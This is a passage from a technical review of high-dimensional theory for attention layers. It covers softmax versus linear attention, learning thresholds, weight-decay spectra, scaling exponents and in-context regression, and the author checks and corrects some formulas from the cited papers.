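Softmax differs from linear attention in applying an exponential and dividing by the sum over all tokens. The last row of the table isolates the effect of the division. Without a signal, the best prediction is a plain average, with weight 1/L on every token. Softmax gives these weights when k = 0. Linear attention must use the same weight for all lengths, and the best one is ½, so its risks for lengths 1, 2 and 3 are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, compared with 0, 0.5 and 0.67 for softmax.

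Duranthon and colleagues numerically minimised the risk for two more activations to separate the two properties when there is a signal. The first applies 1 + erf to each score separately, with a learned offset, so its weights are not normalised. The second normalises the softplus function log(1 + e^x), which grows only linearly for large x. Both had risks between those of linear attention and softmax. Varying the sequence length made the erf layer perform worse, but not the softplus layer. Longer sequences widened the gap between softplus and softmax.

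A rough calculation shows why linear growth is too slow. Suppose one of ten tokens is relevant and has a projection of 4, while the other nine have projections of typical size 1. With large key weights, softplus is nearly max(x, 0), which averages 0.4 for an irrelevant token. The relevant token then gets about 4/(4 + 9 × 0.4) = 53% of the weight. With exp(4χ) in place of softplus, it gets more than 99%.

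The term "linear attention" can be misleading here because in practice it often refers to normalised layers that replace the exponential with a product of query and key features, which reduces computation on long sequences. This model has no learned queries, so softmax is itself a special case of such a layer. The results therefore concern the choice of activation and do not measure what a language model loses by compressing its queries and keys into a limited number of features.

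### Whether SGD finds these solutions

The minimal risks above assume that the three confusion overlaps are zero, and there is good reason to expect them to stay there. Reversing the tokens' components along v* and along the part of v orthogonal to v* flips the sign of the label. If the confusion overlaps are zero, it also flips the sign of the output. More generally, it has the same effect on the risk as reversing the signs of these overlaps. The risk is therefore symmetric in them, and its gradient at zero has no component that would make them grow.

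A random start is close to this restricted set but not on it, with overlaps of about 1/√d. Duranthon and colleagues tested such starts by following the population gradient from at least twenty randomly perturbed points per setting. The perturbations went up to 0.1, the typical overlap at d = 100, and every run ended on the restricted set. But they did not prove that noisy SGD stays near the set. A simple argument from the shape of the risk would not work, because the risk has worse minima outside the set, where k and v swap roles.

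An earlier proof by Marion and colleagues has the same gap. They proved that gradient descent on the population risk finds both directions, up to a shared sign, from almost any start within the restricted set. In practice, one can't choose such a start because the set depends on the unknown k* and v*. In their simulations from general starts, training recovered the directions when λ decreased, but not consistently when λ stayed constant.

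The activation also determines how quickly learning starts. At a random start, the slope of the risk with respect to m_v is −2 times the average weight on the relevant token. For softmax at a fixed length L, this is −2/L, so v begins to align without a long plateau. The slope with respect to the overlap of k with k* is initially zero, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the softmax unchanged, but it becomes non-zero once v has aligned. With a_i = score_i or a_i = erf(score_i), both slopes are zero at the start, which is why Duranthon and colleagues add a constant to these activations.

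### Learning from a fixed dataset

In the same paper, Duranthon and colleagues used the replica method to predict the test error of the regularised empirical risk minimiser when n is proportional to d. They compared the predictions with the results of training by a quasi-Newton method, which uses the slope of the loss and an estimate of its curvature. They used three-token sequences and set nd = 10^8, so a dataset with n = 4d had d = 5,000 and n = 20,000. They started training from random weights and chose the regularisation to minimise the test error.

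The simulations agreed closely with the predictions. Softmax had a lower error than linear attention in every setting compared. It was no longer optimal, because it had to estimate k* and v* from limited data, but its gap to the Bayes-optimal error shrank as n/d grew.

The agreement weakened when regularisation was low. For the largest-projection task, training from random weights then missed the global minimum, and starting at the true directions restored the agreement. For the spiked task with ν = 1, the paper could not identify the cause of a discrepancy, but suggests a failure of replica symmetry or numerical error. Random starts were therefore observed to work well with suitable regularisation, but there is no general proof that they do.

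The best known first-order algorithm does not always reach the Bayes-optimal error. With noiseless labels, the data contain enough information to find v* once n exceeds d, but the algorithm needs more samples. In the "hard phase" between these two thresholds, the equations have a good solution that the algorithm does not reach from an uninformed start. The phase widens with L and narrows as the signal grows. Duranthon and colleagues suggest sparsity as a cause. Flattening the sequence turns the task into a regression with Ld coefficients, only a fraction 1/L of them nonzero, and similar sparse problems also have hard phases.

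Training labels help locate the relevant token even when ν = 0. If v already correlates with v*, the token whose projection on v is closest to the label is more likely to be the relevant one, and identifying that token improves v. New sequences have no labels, so even a layer that has learned v* perfectly must average over all their tokens.

### Detecting a weak signal

*High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (Barnfield, Cui and Lu, 2026) studies a related task with a yes-or-no label. In positive samples, R of the L tokens contain a signal θξ, where ξ is a hidden unit vector, while negative samples contain only noise. The classifier uses a query vector q to compute a softmax-weighted average of the tokens, then applies a linear readout.

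Averaging all tokens equally reduces the signal to θR/L and the noise along ξ to 1/√L, so the signal-to-noise ratio is θR/√L. With L = 10, R = 1, θ = 5 and equally common labels, the best classifier based on this average is wrong 21% of the time. Softmax attention with a very large query along ξ selects the token with the largest projection onto ξ. Classifying a sample as positive when that projection exceeds 2.9 gives an error of about 2%.

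For long sequences and fixed R, Barnfield and colleagues prove that linear classifiers need θ to grow faster than √L for their error to vanish, even with separate weights for every position. For attention, θ of order log L is enough. An earlier version of the paper, Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025), gives a lower sufficient value of c√(2 log L) for any fixed c > 1. The selection argument supports this lower value, since the largest of L noise projections is about √(2 log L), which is also the threshold in the spiked regression task. At L = 10,000, √L is 100, log L is 9.2 and √(2 log L) is 4.3.

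The earlier version also proves that applying an S-shaped function to each score separately, without normalisation, still requires a signal of order √L. This result depends on the function having no adjustable offset. About half of the irrelevant tokens have positive scores, so a step at zero lets them all through. With a learned offset, the layer could place the step just above √(2 log L) and exclude nearly all irrelevant tokens. A threshold can therefore replace normalisation across tokens when the length is known, but it would have to change with L.

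### Alignment after two gradient steps

These thresholds assume ideal weights. To study learning, Barnfield and colleagues fix L and let n grow in proportion to d. They start all weights at zero, so the layer initially averages the tokens. They then take two gradient steps on the same n_0 samples, freeze q, and fit the readout to n_1 new samples.

The first step cannot move q, because the readout vector w is still zero. It does move w towards the signal, to a cosine similarity of

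1 / √(1 + L/[α_0(πθR)²]),

where α_0 = n_0/d and π is the fraction of positive samples. In the ten-token example with α_0 = 4, this is 0.85. The second step moves q by multiplying w by the covariance of the tokens within each sample and weighting each sample by its current error. In positive samples, the tokens vary more along ξ because only some contain the signal, so this step can amplify the component of w along ξ. As α_0 grows, the absolute cosine similarity between q and ξ approaches 1, with an error proportional to 1/α_0.

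The sign can be wrong, however. For the squared loss and a small first step, the formulas in the earlier version imply that q points towards the signal only if

θ²π(R − R²/L) > (L − 1)(1 − 2π).

With L = 10, R = 1, θ = 2 and 20% positive samples, the left side is 0.72 and the right side is 5.4, so q points away from the signal. The right side comes from the label imbalance, which the bias has not yet offset. Under the squared loss, a learning rate of 1 for the bias removes this term. For the logistic loss, Barnfield and colleagues likewise recommend a large bias step when positives are rare.

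Once q is frozen, the softmax depends only on the tokens' projections onto q, and fitting the readout is a convex problem. Barnfield and colleagues therefore prove exact limits for the training loss and test error without the replica method. Simulations of the ten-token example at d = 1,000 matched these limits, and attention outperformed both linear classifiers. But if q is poorly aligned, attention can do worse than a linear classifier even with unlimited data for the readout.

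They also calculate each classifier's capacity, the largest n_1/d at which it can typically separate the training labels perfectly. The capacity formulas rest on a heuristic step and remain a conjecture, although they agree well with simulations at d = 2,000. With two tokens, θ = 2 and a nearly perfect query, attention had a higher capacity than equal averaging. The linear classifier with separate weights for each position had the highest capacity. It has L times as many weights as equal averaging, so its capacity is always exactly L times as high. But a high capacity alone doesn't show that a model can find the relevant token, since with unlimited data both linear classifiers reach the same test error under the squared loss.

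## Deep and high-rank attention trained on a fixed dataset

The fixed-dataset results described so far concern one attention layer with a few hidden directions. Troiani and colleagues stack several such layers, and Boncoraglio and colleagues, in two papers, let the rank of a single layer grow with d.

### Several layers as one link function

In the model of Troiani and colleagues, each layer replaces every token with a mixture of all the tokens and adds c times the original token through a skip connection. The label is the last layer's attention matrix.

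The layers have no value matrices or feed-forward networks, so every token at every layer is a weighted sum of the L original tokens. Its projection on a later layer's weight vector is the same weighted sum of the original tokens' projections. The label therefore depends on the input only through the original tokens' projections on the weights of all layers. With two rank-one layers and two tokens, there are four such projections for any d.

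For example, let c = 1, and let the two tokens have projections of 1 and −1 on the second layer's vector. If both have a projection of 1 on the first layer's vector, each token attends equally to both tokens in the first layer. The projections on the second layer's vector are then 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 and 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, so each token puts 88% of its second-layer attention on itself. If the projections on the first layer's vector are instead 2 and −2, each token attends almost only to itself in the first layer. The projections on the second layer's vector then double to about 2 and −2, and each token puts more than 99.9% of its second-layer attention on itself.

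The whole stack is thus a sequence multi-index model with a complicated link function. The same argument covers untied weights and several heads. According to Troiani and colleagues, Hugo Cui's *High-dimensional learning of narrow neural networks* (2025) had already used the replica method to study empirical risk minimisation for this class of models, but it did not connect them to deep attention or give the limits on what any learner can achieve.

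Troiani and colleagues state those limits as theorems. Their formula for the Bayes-optimal error assumes a smooth, bounded link function, vanishing label noise and a unique solution to an optimisation problem over the overlaps. Their outlined proof flattens each sequence into a vector of Ld numbers. The weights then form a matrix with L identical blocks, and earlier theorems on multi-index models apply with small changes.

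### The last layer becomes learnable first

Reversing the sign of a layer's weights leaves tied attention unchanged, so message passing that starts at zero overlap stays there. Troiani and colleagues therefore give the algorithm an arbitrarily small hint about the true weights and calculate when it amplifies the hint. For a rank-one layer, starting with no other knowledge, this happens once n exceeds the value given by

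d/n = Σ_ij E[(E[z_i z_j | y] − δ_ij)²],

where z_i is token i's projection on the layer's vector, y is the label, and δ_ij is 1 for i = j and 0 otherwise. The sum measures how much the label reveals about products of projections. If a single token has the label y = z², for instance, the label reveals the product exactly. The average of (z² − 1)² is 2, so the threshold is n = d/2.

For two rank-one layers, two tokens and c = 1, the paper reports that the second layer becomes learnable at n ≈ 0.14d and the first at n ≈ 0.79d. This order likely arises because the second layer determines the label directly, while the first affects it only by mixing the second layer's inputs. The calculation of the first layer's threshold assumes perfect knowledge of the second layer. When Troiani and colleagues fixed the second layer's overlap in the equations at n = d, the first layer remained unlearned unless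 that overlap was almost 1.

The value of 0.14 is slightly below the minimum the formula allows. Even if the label determined both of the second layer's projections up to a common sign, the sum would be 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6 and the threshold would be d/6 ≈ 0.17d, and not knowing the first layer can only reduce the information available. The numerical method may explain the discrepancy, since it integrates over a limited range and averages only 1,440 random samples. The difference between the layers is still large despite this discrepancy.

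Message passing reached the same error whether it started from a weak or a strong hint, which suggests it is optimal for this target. With three layers, the last layer again became learnable first, while the other two appeared to share a threshold. Troiani and colleagues conjecture that this pattern holds for deeper stacks. In the limit of many layers, with skip connections whose strength grows in proportion to depth, the layers before the last contribute through the average of their attention matrices, so their order no longer matters.

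The second layer is also learned before the first during training. At d = 1,000 and n = 1.2d, message passing learned the second layer within a few iterations and began to learn the first after about ten. In eight runs of SGD at d = 500 and n = 15d, the second layer started to align after one pass through the data, and the first followed once the second was almost perfect. These runs used each batch for three consecutive steps, and no equations describe their SGD dynamics.

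Troiani and colleagues trained a small transformer on TREC, a dataset of about 5,500 real questions in six classes. The model had two tied attention layers, each with d = 128 and rank 64, followed by a linear classifier. The first layer approached its final weights before the second, which supports the theory's prediction that layers learn in stages but reverses the predicted order. The experiment differs from the theory in several ways that could matter, including its higher rank, lack of skip connections and very small initial weights. It also tracked similarity to the final weights, which measures when a layer stops changing rather than when it recovers a known target.

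### Why high-rank attention needs order d² samples

Boncoraglio and colleagues consider the attention-indexed model, whose hidden matrix S* has rank r = ρd. For one tied layer with noiseless labels, counting unknowns gives the right number of samples. A symmetric matrix of this rank has about (ρ − ρ²/2)d² free parameters when ρ is at most 1. A sequence has L(L + 1)/2 different scores, because the score matrix is symmetric, and the softmax hides one of these numbers, a constant shared by all the scores. Each sequence therefore supplies (L² + L − 2)/2 measurements. Setting the total number of measurements equal to the number of unknowns gives

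n = 2(ρ − ρ²/2)d² / (L² + L − 2).

For two tokens, d = 100 and ρ = 0.5, this is 1,875 sequences. It is also exactly the number at which the Bayes-optimal error reaches zero in the replica calculation of Boncoraglio and colleagues. Below it, the error is positive but does not depend on the softmax temperature, because the noiseless label reveals the same score differences at any finite temperature. With two tokens, the hidden constant raises the required number of samples by a factor of 1.5. (A sentence in the paper implies a factor of 4/3, which disagrees with its own formula for the threshold.)

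Replacing the softmax with a hard maximum removes this sharp end point. The label then gives only the position of the highest-scoring token, and for two tokens the Bayes-optimal error falls roughly as d²/n without reaching zero at any finite n/d². When r is much smaller than d, the relevant number of samples is of order dr, and below a threshold the data do not reduce the error. The paper gives this threshold as 0.563dr, but it uses a two-variable Gaussian density where the formula requires the derivative of a cumulative probability. With the correct derivative, the threshold is about 0.40dr.

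The paper also compares the softmax prediction with training. At d = 100, message passing matched the Bayes-optimal error. Single runs of Adam from random weights had a higher error, but averaging the matrices from many runs brought the error close to the optimum. Averaging plausibly helps because the Bayes-optimal estimate is itself an average over all matrices that fit the data. Single and averaged runs both appeared to reach zero error at the predicted threshold, and Boncoraglio and colleagues say nobody yet understands why.

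The general equations also allow several high-rank layers, but evaluating them requires removing correlated noise from several matrices at once, which the paper describes as an open problem. Its explicit results are for one layer, so they don't show whether the last layer is also learned first at high rank.

### What weight decay selects

In practice, training minimises a loss instead of averaging over all possible weights. *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues, 2025) solves this case for a single tied head with weights W, squared loss and the penalty λ‖W‖², where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The target has the same form, but with random noise added to its scores before the softmax. The number of samples is again proportional to d².

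The penalty on W is, up to a constant factor, the sum of the eigenvalues of the learned matrix S, because ‖W‖² is the trace of WWᵀ. For a matrix without negative eigenvalues, this sum is the nuclear norm, and penalising it favours low rank. For example, a matrix with eigenvalues 1, 1, 1, 1 has nuclear norm 4, while a rank-one matrix with eigenvalues 2, 0, 0, 0 has nuclear norm 2. A penalty on the squared entries of S would be the same for both. The paper proves this equivalence, and also that weight decay on separate query and key matrices acts as a nuclear-norm penalty on their product.

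The main result predicts the training and test errors at the global minimum from six numbers. Three describe the learned matrix: its overlap with the target, its size and the flatness of the loss around it. The other three describe an equivalent task in which the learner observes the target matrix directly, but with random noise added. They set the strengths of the signal and the noise, and how strongly the data constrain the solution. One part of the formula describes how a sequence's scores adjust to fit its label, and the other describes how the penalty changes the eigenvalues. The six numbers must satisfy both parts at once.

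Boncoraglio and colleagues present this result as a claim with a proof sketch. A complete proof would have to show that independent Gaussian matrices can replace the products of tokens in each sequence, and to extend existing one-token arguments to several tokens. The claim also requires the student to have high enough rank and the message-passing algorithm to be stable at the solution. They checked this stability numerically for the plotted cases.

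The loss is not convex, but in simulations with d = 100 and two tokens, students of rank 75 and 100 trained with Adam closely matched the predicted test error. Both ranks gave the same error, as predicted, because weight decay sets the surplus eigenvalues to zero. Raising the rank beyond the number of remaining eigenvalues therefore does not change the error.

With weak weight decay and noisy labels, the test error peaks near the interpolation threshold, the largest number of samples the student can fit perfectly. For two tokens, this threshold is d²/8 when noise dominates the learned spectrum. A full symmetric matrix has about d²/2 free entries, but requiring its eigenvalues to be nonnegative halves the number of random labels it can fit, and each sequence provides two measurements. Stronger weight decay removes the peak.

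### Training the factors or their product

Boncoraglio and colleagues compare this method with training the entries of S directly under a penalty on their squares. Training S directly allows more matrices, because S can then have negative eigenvalues, but it gave a higher test error at every sample size they tested. The comparison used d = 100, a target of rank 5, noisy labels and the best penalty for each method.

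The difference is easiest to calculate with noiseless labels and a vanishing penalty. Direct training then selects the matrix with the smallest squared entries among all those that fit the data. In effect, this projects the target onto the measured directions and leaves a fraction

1 − (L² + L − 2)n/d²

of its squared size unlearned. (The paper's appendix prints 1 − 2n/d², which corresponds to one measurement per sequence.) This fraction does not depend on the target's rank, so direct training needs d²/4 sequences with two tokens even for a very simple target. Training the factors selects the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm and needs less data when the target has low rank.

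Evaluating the formulas in the two papers for two tokens and d = 100 gives the following numbers of sequences for perfect recovery:

| Rank of the target | Bayes-optimal | Training the factors | Training the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 244 | 460 | 2,500 |
| 50 | 1,875 | 2,110 | 2,500 |

Xu and colleagues also found that tied attention has an advantage over direct optimisation under one-pass SGD, but that advantage came mostly from the positive trace of the initial weights. Here the advantage comes from the solution that the penalty selects and from the exclusion of negative eigenvalues, so a better initialisation would not help direct optimisation.

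### The spectrum of the learned weights

A second claim, with the same assumptions and level of proof, gives the full spectrum of the learned matrix. In the high-dimensional limit, its eigenvalues have the same distribution as those of

η [S* + δZ − εI]₊.

Here Z is a random symmetric matrix with eigenvalues between −2 and 2, I is the identity matrix, and the brackets set negative eigenvalues to zero. The number δ measures the noise from limited data, ε grows with the weight decay, and η is an overall scale. The singular values of W are the square roots of these eigenvalues, up to a constant.

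Weight decay thus subtracts the same amount from every eigenvalue, which removes the small ones. The squared penalty in direct training instead shrinks every eigenvalue by the same factor and keeps all the noise directions.

Suppose δ = 1 and ε = 0.5. Before the final rescaling, the noise produces a continuous range of eigenvalues up to 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. An isolated target eigenvalue s produces an outlier above this range only if s exceeds δ, and the outlier is then at s + δ²/s − ε. A target eigenvalue of 3 produces an outlier at 2.83, while one of 0.8 produces none. An outlier therefore represents a learned feature, and the continuous range is mostly noise.

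Boncoraglio and colleagues compared this prediction with the results of training with Adam at d = 200, for a target of rank proportional to d. With 2,000 samples, many singular values were zero. As the dataset grew to 20,000, 160,000 and 1.6 million samples, the spectrum spread out and finally split into two groups, one corresponding to the target. The predictions matched the histograms at each size, including the peak at zero.

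### How learning one mode at a time gives a power law

A power-law learning curve appears when the target's eigenvalues themselves follow a power law. Let the i-th eigenvalue of S* be √d i^(−γ), with γ > 1/2. With weak weight decay, the noise level δ is about d/√n, ignoring constants. The student recovers mode i (the i-th eigenvalue and its direction) once √d i^(−γ) exceeds δ, which takes about

n = d i^(2γ)

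samples. For γ = 0.75, the first mode needs about d samples, the fourth 8d and the sixteenth 64d.

With n samples, the student has therefore recovered about K = (n/d)^(1/(2γ)) modes. The error from the missing modes is the sum of their squared eigenvalues, divided by d:

Σ_{i>K} i^(−2γ) ≈ K^(1−2γ)/(2γ − 1).

Substituting K shows that this error falls as (n/d)^(−1 + 1/(2γ)). The noise in the K recovered modes adds an error of the same order, about Kδ²/d. Each mode appears abruptly at its own threshold, but the many small drops in error, at regularly increasing sample sizes, add up to a smooth power law. For γ = 0.75, the exponent is −1/3, so halving this error takes eight times as much data.

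The student can also overfit. With very weak weight decay, noise adds an error of order (n/d²)^(2/5), which grows with n until the interpolation threshold. Ignoring constants, for γ = 0.75 and d = 200 this added error overtakes the falling error at about n = 18d, so the clean power law holds only over a short range of n. Stronger weight decay can suppress the overfitting, and with the best λ the exponent remains −1 + 1/(2γ). This is also the best possible exponent in a classical sparse regression problem.

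If weight decay is too strong, the cut-off depends on it rather than on the noise. The threshold ε is then of order λd²/n, and the same calculation gives the second row of the table. In every row, the excess error is the error above the plateau that remains in that regime with unlimited data.

| Regime | Excess error, ignoring constants | Power of n for γ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| d ≪ n ≪ d², weak weight decay | (n/d)^(−1 + 1/(2γ)) + (n/d²)^(2/5) | −1/3, until overfitting dominates |
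| Weight decay hides many modes | (λd^(3/2)/n)^(2 − 1/γ) | −2/3 |
| Weight decay shrinks the modes but hides almost none | (λd²/n)² | −2 |
| n ≫ d², weak weight decay | d²/n | −1 |

Under strong weight decay, the error falls faster partly because the penalty makes it unnecessarily large when the dataset is small. For a fixed λ, the penalty matters less as the dataset grows, so a steeper curve does not mean better learning here.

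These exponents are less certain than the error formula for n proportional to d², because they rest on a further conjecture that the formula also holds for other growth rates of n and for a λ that changes with d. Results from Adam, averaged over eight runs, matched the predicted curves well at d = 200 and γ = 0.75 for three strengths of weight decay. In single runs at d = 400, the learned spectrum also developed the predicted heavy tail between 4,000 and 400,000 samples.

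The theory explains how a power law in the target produces a power law in the learning curve, but it assumes the value of the task's exponent γ. The curve describes how the error at the end of training changes as the dataset grows. It doesn't show how fast the error falls during training, and a wider student doesn't reduce the error further once its rank is high enough. The result therefore covers only scaling with data, which is one part of the scaling laws measured in language models.

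## In-context regression: a second family of solvable attention models

In the models so far, the hidden directions are the same for every sequence, so training can store them in the weights. In-context regression uses a new direction for each sequence, and the attention layer has to infer it from examples in that sequence. This is a simple version of in-context learning, in which a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. Most of the exact results come from groups outside EPFL, so they help check which conclusions depend on one family of models.

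### How attention can take a gradient step

Each sequence contains L pairs (x_i, y_i) with y_i = w · x_i plus noise, followed by a query x_q whose label is missing. The task vector w changes from sequence to sequence. A simple way to predict the missing label is to start from the guess ŵ = 0 and take one gradient descent step on the error over the context,

(1/2L) Σ (y_i − ŵ · x_i)².

The gradient at zero is −(1/L) Σ y_i x_i. A step of size γ therefore gives ŵ = (γ/L) Σ y_i x_i, and the prediction is

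ŵ · x_q = (1/L) Σ y_i (γ x_i · x_q).

The right side is an attention layer without a softmax. Token i's value is its label, and its score is γ times the dot product of x_i and x_q. For example, w = (2, −1) gives (1, 0) the label 2 and (0, 1) the label −1. For the query (1, 1), both dot products are 1, so the layer outputs γ(2 − 1)/2. This equals the correct label, 1, when γ = 2.

A trained layer can replace γ with a d × d matrix Γ, which allows different step sizes in different directions. Linear attention is poor at picking out one relevant token, but this task doesn't require that, because every pair carries information about w.

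### Exact errors for a fixed training set

Lu, Letey and colleagues solved this layer for n training sequences in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024). They dropped some weights that symmetry suggests are unnecessary, which left little more than Γ. The prediction is linear in Γ, so training with weight decay is a ridge regression with about d² coefficients.

Their limit lets three quantities grow with d:

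- The context length is L = αd, because estimating w takes order d pairs.
- The training sequences share K = κd different task vectors, because fewer would not cover all directions.
- The number of sequences is n = τd², to match the number of coefficients.

The last scale is the same as for high-rank attention, but L now grows too, whereas most of the earlier models keep it fixed.

Let the labels have variance 1 plus noise of variance σ². With unlimited training sequences and tasks, their formula for the error on new tasks reduces to

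σ² + (1 + σ²)/(α + 1 + σ²).

Without noise this is 1/(1 + α), or 0.5 at L = d, although least squares would recover w exactly from d pairs. One gradient step cannot correct for chance correlations among the inputs in a particular context.

When contexts are long and there are many tasks but n is limited, the error without weight decay is 1 − τ + σ²/(1 − τ) for τ < 1 and σ²τ/(τ − 1) for τ > 1, where τ = n/d². With σ² = 0.01, the error is 0.52 at n = 0.5d², 1.01 at 0.99d² and 0.02 at 2d². The error peaks at the interpolation threshold, n = d², as in high-rank attention, and weight decay flattens the peak. Parts of the derivation are heuristic, but simulations at d = 100 agree with it.

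### From training tasks to new tasks

Lu and colleagues measure memorisation by the gap between the error on new tasks and the error on the K training tasks. If α and τ both go to infinity while their ratio c = α/τ stays fixed, the gap is

(1 − κ)[1 + cσ²/(1 + σ²)] for κ < 1, and 0 for κ > 1.

(The paper defines the constant as τ/α, but its general error formula gives α/τ.)

Geometry explains the first factor. With d = 100 and K = 40, the training tasks span only 40 dimensions. No training label depends on the other 60, so the layer does not learn to use them and misses 60% of the signal in a typical new task. The layer has therefore memorised the subspace spanned by the training tasks rather than the individual vectors. A predictor built on the assumption that w is one of the K training vectors would need a number of tasks exponential in d to handle new ones well.

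When K ≤ d and n ≥ Kd, the noise term makes the error on new tasks grow without bound as the context length L increases. In the missing dimensions, the regression's training inputs are small chance fluctuations, which an unregularised fit uses to reproduce label noise. Longer contexts shrink these fluctuations, so the fit needs larger weights, which amplify a new task's signal. Lu and colleagues attribute the divergence to the lack of weight decay.

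The sharp transition at K = d also requires long contexts. At finite α, the gap shrinks gradually, as 1/κ for large κ.

Small softmax transformers behave similarly. Lu and colleagues trained several architectures at d between 20 and 80 and fitted a power law to the number of sequences at which the training error stopped reaching zero. The exponent was 1.66 for softmax attention alone, and 2.13 and 2.08 for transformers with two and three blocks, close to the predicted 2. In the two-block model, the gap approached zero at K somewhat below d. These runs made thousands of passes over a fixed dataset. Language models are mostly trained on fresh data, and Lu and colleagues do not expect them to show the error peak.

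Two further results show that "memorisation" can have other causes. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, solve gradient descent on a fixed dataset at any finite size. At d = 10 and L = 100, the test loss rose during training with 10 sequences and fell with 100. Each sequence had its own task, so n and K were equal. The layer had 110 weights, and the failure at n = 10 looks like ordinary overfitting, not only a lack of task directions. They say their transition is not a thermodynamic one, because all sizes are finite. *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks In-Context* gives exact errors for tasks confined to a few dimensions, and finds a sharp transition governed by the structure of the tasks.

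### Why the factorisation of the weights changes the loss curve

*Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studies gradient flow on the population risk at finite d and L. It compares heads with one merged query-key matrix to heads with separate query and key weights. Both can reach the same final solution, but their loss curves differ.

With merged weights and a small initialisation, the loss has one plateau and one abrupt drop. When the inputs have equal variance in all directions, the size of the learned Γ follows an S-shaped curve, for which Zhang and colleagues give an exact formula. For d = 4, L = 31 and initial weights of norm 0.001, the size reaches half its final value at time 3.6 by their formula, and the rise from 10% to 90% of that value takes only 1.1 units of time.

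With separate rank-one weights, the loss can have d plateaus and d drops. Each drop occurs when one head aligns with the next eigenvector of the input covariance, in order of decreasing eigenvalue. In one simulation with eigenvalues 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and L = 31, the loss curves matched the formula, which gives plateaus at 1, 0.64, 0.38 and 0.21 and a final loss of 0.14. If training stops after m drops, the layer performs regression on only the first m principal components.

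Zhang and colleagues prove that 2^d such fixed points exist. The claim that training visits d + 1 of them in this order depends on an approximate form for the weights, which simulations support.

The number of weight factors explains much of the difference. Suppose Γ is a product of p factors that all have size w. The gradient for one factor contains the product of the other p − 1, so early growth follows dw/dt = w^(p−1), ignoring constants. The table gives the time w takes to reach 1 under this equation. The five-factor row corresponds to a deeper model discussed below, in which the input embedding appears twice.

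| Trained weights | p | Time from w = 0.1 | Time from w = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Γ itself | 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Value, merged query-key | 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Value, query, key | 3 | 9 | 99 |
| Value, query, key, embedding twice | 5 | 333 | 333,333 |

Plateaus are thus very sensitive to the initial scale, and when Zhang and colleagues increased it, they shortened and eventually disappeared. The paper notes that practical initialisations often fall between these extremes. The number of plateaus also depends on the rank of the heads. With d = 8, heads of rank 1, 2 and 4 produced eight, four and two clear plateaus respectively, because once a head's value weight has grown, its remaining query-key pairs learn quickly. Softmax versions of both layers showed the same contrast between one loss drop and several.

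Merged and separate weights also need enough data to reach equivalent end points. In *Spin glass model of in-context learning* (2024), they reached similar solutions when n > d², but separate weights had lower test error when n < d².

### Several softmax heads

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning*, let each label have several entries, each a separate regression task that uses its own block of input coordinates. They prove that gradient flow from a special initialisation assigns one head to each task.

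For a given task, each head has an attention strength and an output weight, and the larger either one is, the faster the other grows relative to its current size. Both therefore grow fastest in the head with the largest initial output weight. The loss barely moves at first, then drops abruptly at a time inversely proportional to the initial attention strength, and finally converges. The other heads' output weights for that task end up smaller by a factor exponential in the square root of the embedding dimension.

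Chen and colleagues report that, with H equal tasks, this solution's loss is H times lower than that of the best single head. Under their formulas, the ratio approaches H only for long contexts. With three noiseless tasks, d = 30 and L = 100, as in their simulation, the losses are about 0.21 for this solution and 0.45 for the best single head.

Softmax attention performs worse than linear attention here. For one noiseless task, the best single softmax head analyzed has a loss of 1/(1 + α/e), compared with 1/(1 + α) for linear attention, which gives 0.21 and 0.09 at L = 10d. Regression works best when it averages over many pairs, and exponentiating the scores concentrates the weight on fewer of them. The advantage of softmax in single-location regression therefore comes from the need to select a token and does not extend to attention tasks in general.

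Two softmax heads could avoid most of this disadvantage. If their scores are small and opposite, and their output weights have opposite signs, their combined weight on a pair is proportional to e^s − e^(−s) ≈ 2s, which approximates linear attention. The initialisation of Chen and colleagues rules this out. It sets each head's query weights equal to its key weights, and its value weights equal to its output weights. Gradient flow preserves both equalities, so the products can never become negative. The initialisation also aligns every head with the task blocks. The theorem shows how heads compete for tasks whose coordinates the weights already separate, but not how they would learn those coordinates from random weights.

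### Depth and scaling laws

Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, stack linear attention layers with shared weights, so that each layer takes another gradient step on the same context. Each training context has on the order of d queries, and training needs on the order of d contexts, so the total number of labels is again of order d².

Whether depth helps depends on how the input covariance varies. If inputs have equal variance in all directions, more layers help only when the context is limited. At L = d without noise, their general formula gives a loss of 0.5 for one layer and 0.375 for two, and the loss tends to 0 as depth increases. (Their closed form for one layer, (1 + α)^(−2), would give 0.25, but it conflicts with the general formula and with the result of Lu and colleagues.)

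If the input variance differs across directions but the covariance is the same in every context, one layer is enough for long contexts, because Γ can store the inverse covariance. This solution is brittle to changes in the covariance. If the variance along one eigenvector triples at test time, each layer multiplies the remaining error in that direction by 1 − 3 = −2. With one layer, the squared error in that direction is then 4 times the error from predicting zero, and with four layers it is 256 times.

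When the covariance is randomly rotated from one context to the next, Γ cannot store it, and the layers learn ordinary gradient descent. Depth then helps even with unlimited context. Suppose the k-th eigenvalue of the covariance is k^(−ν), and the directions beyond the k-th contribute k^(−νβ) to the label variance. With a stable step size, p layers can fit only the directions with eigenvalues above about 1/p. These are the first p^(1/ν) directions, and the rest leave an error of order p^(−β). A layer of width N retains about N directions and leaves an error of N^(−νβ). The two errors balance when depth grows as N^ν, which is the paper's optimal shape.

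The full scaling law adds terms for context length, L^(−νβ), and training time, t^(−β/(2+β)). The time exponent depends on the factorisation. For β = 1, the loss falls as t^(−1/3) when training updates Γ directly and as t^(−5/7) when it updates the five factors. The depth exponent is the same in both cases. As in the power-law result for high-rank attention, the exponents follow from power laws built into the data. Bordelon and colleagues also found that depth helped softmax models trained with Adam, although their theory covers only linear attention with fresh data.

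### Heads in the two families

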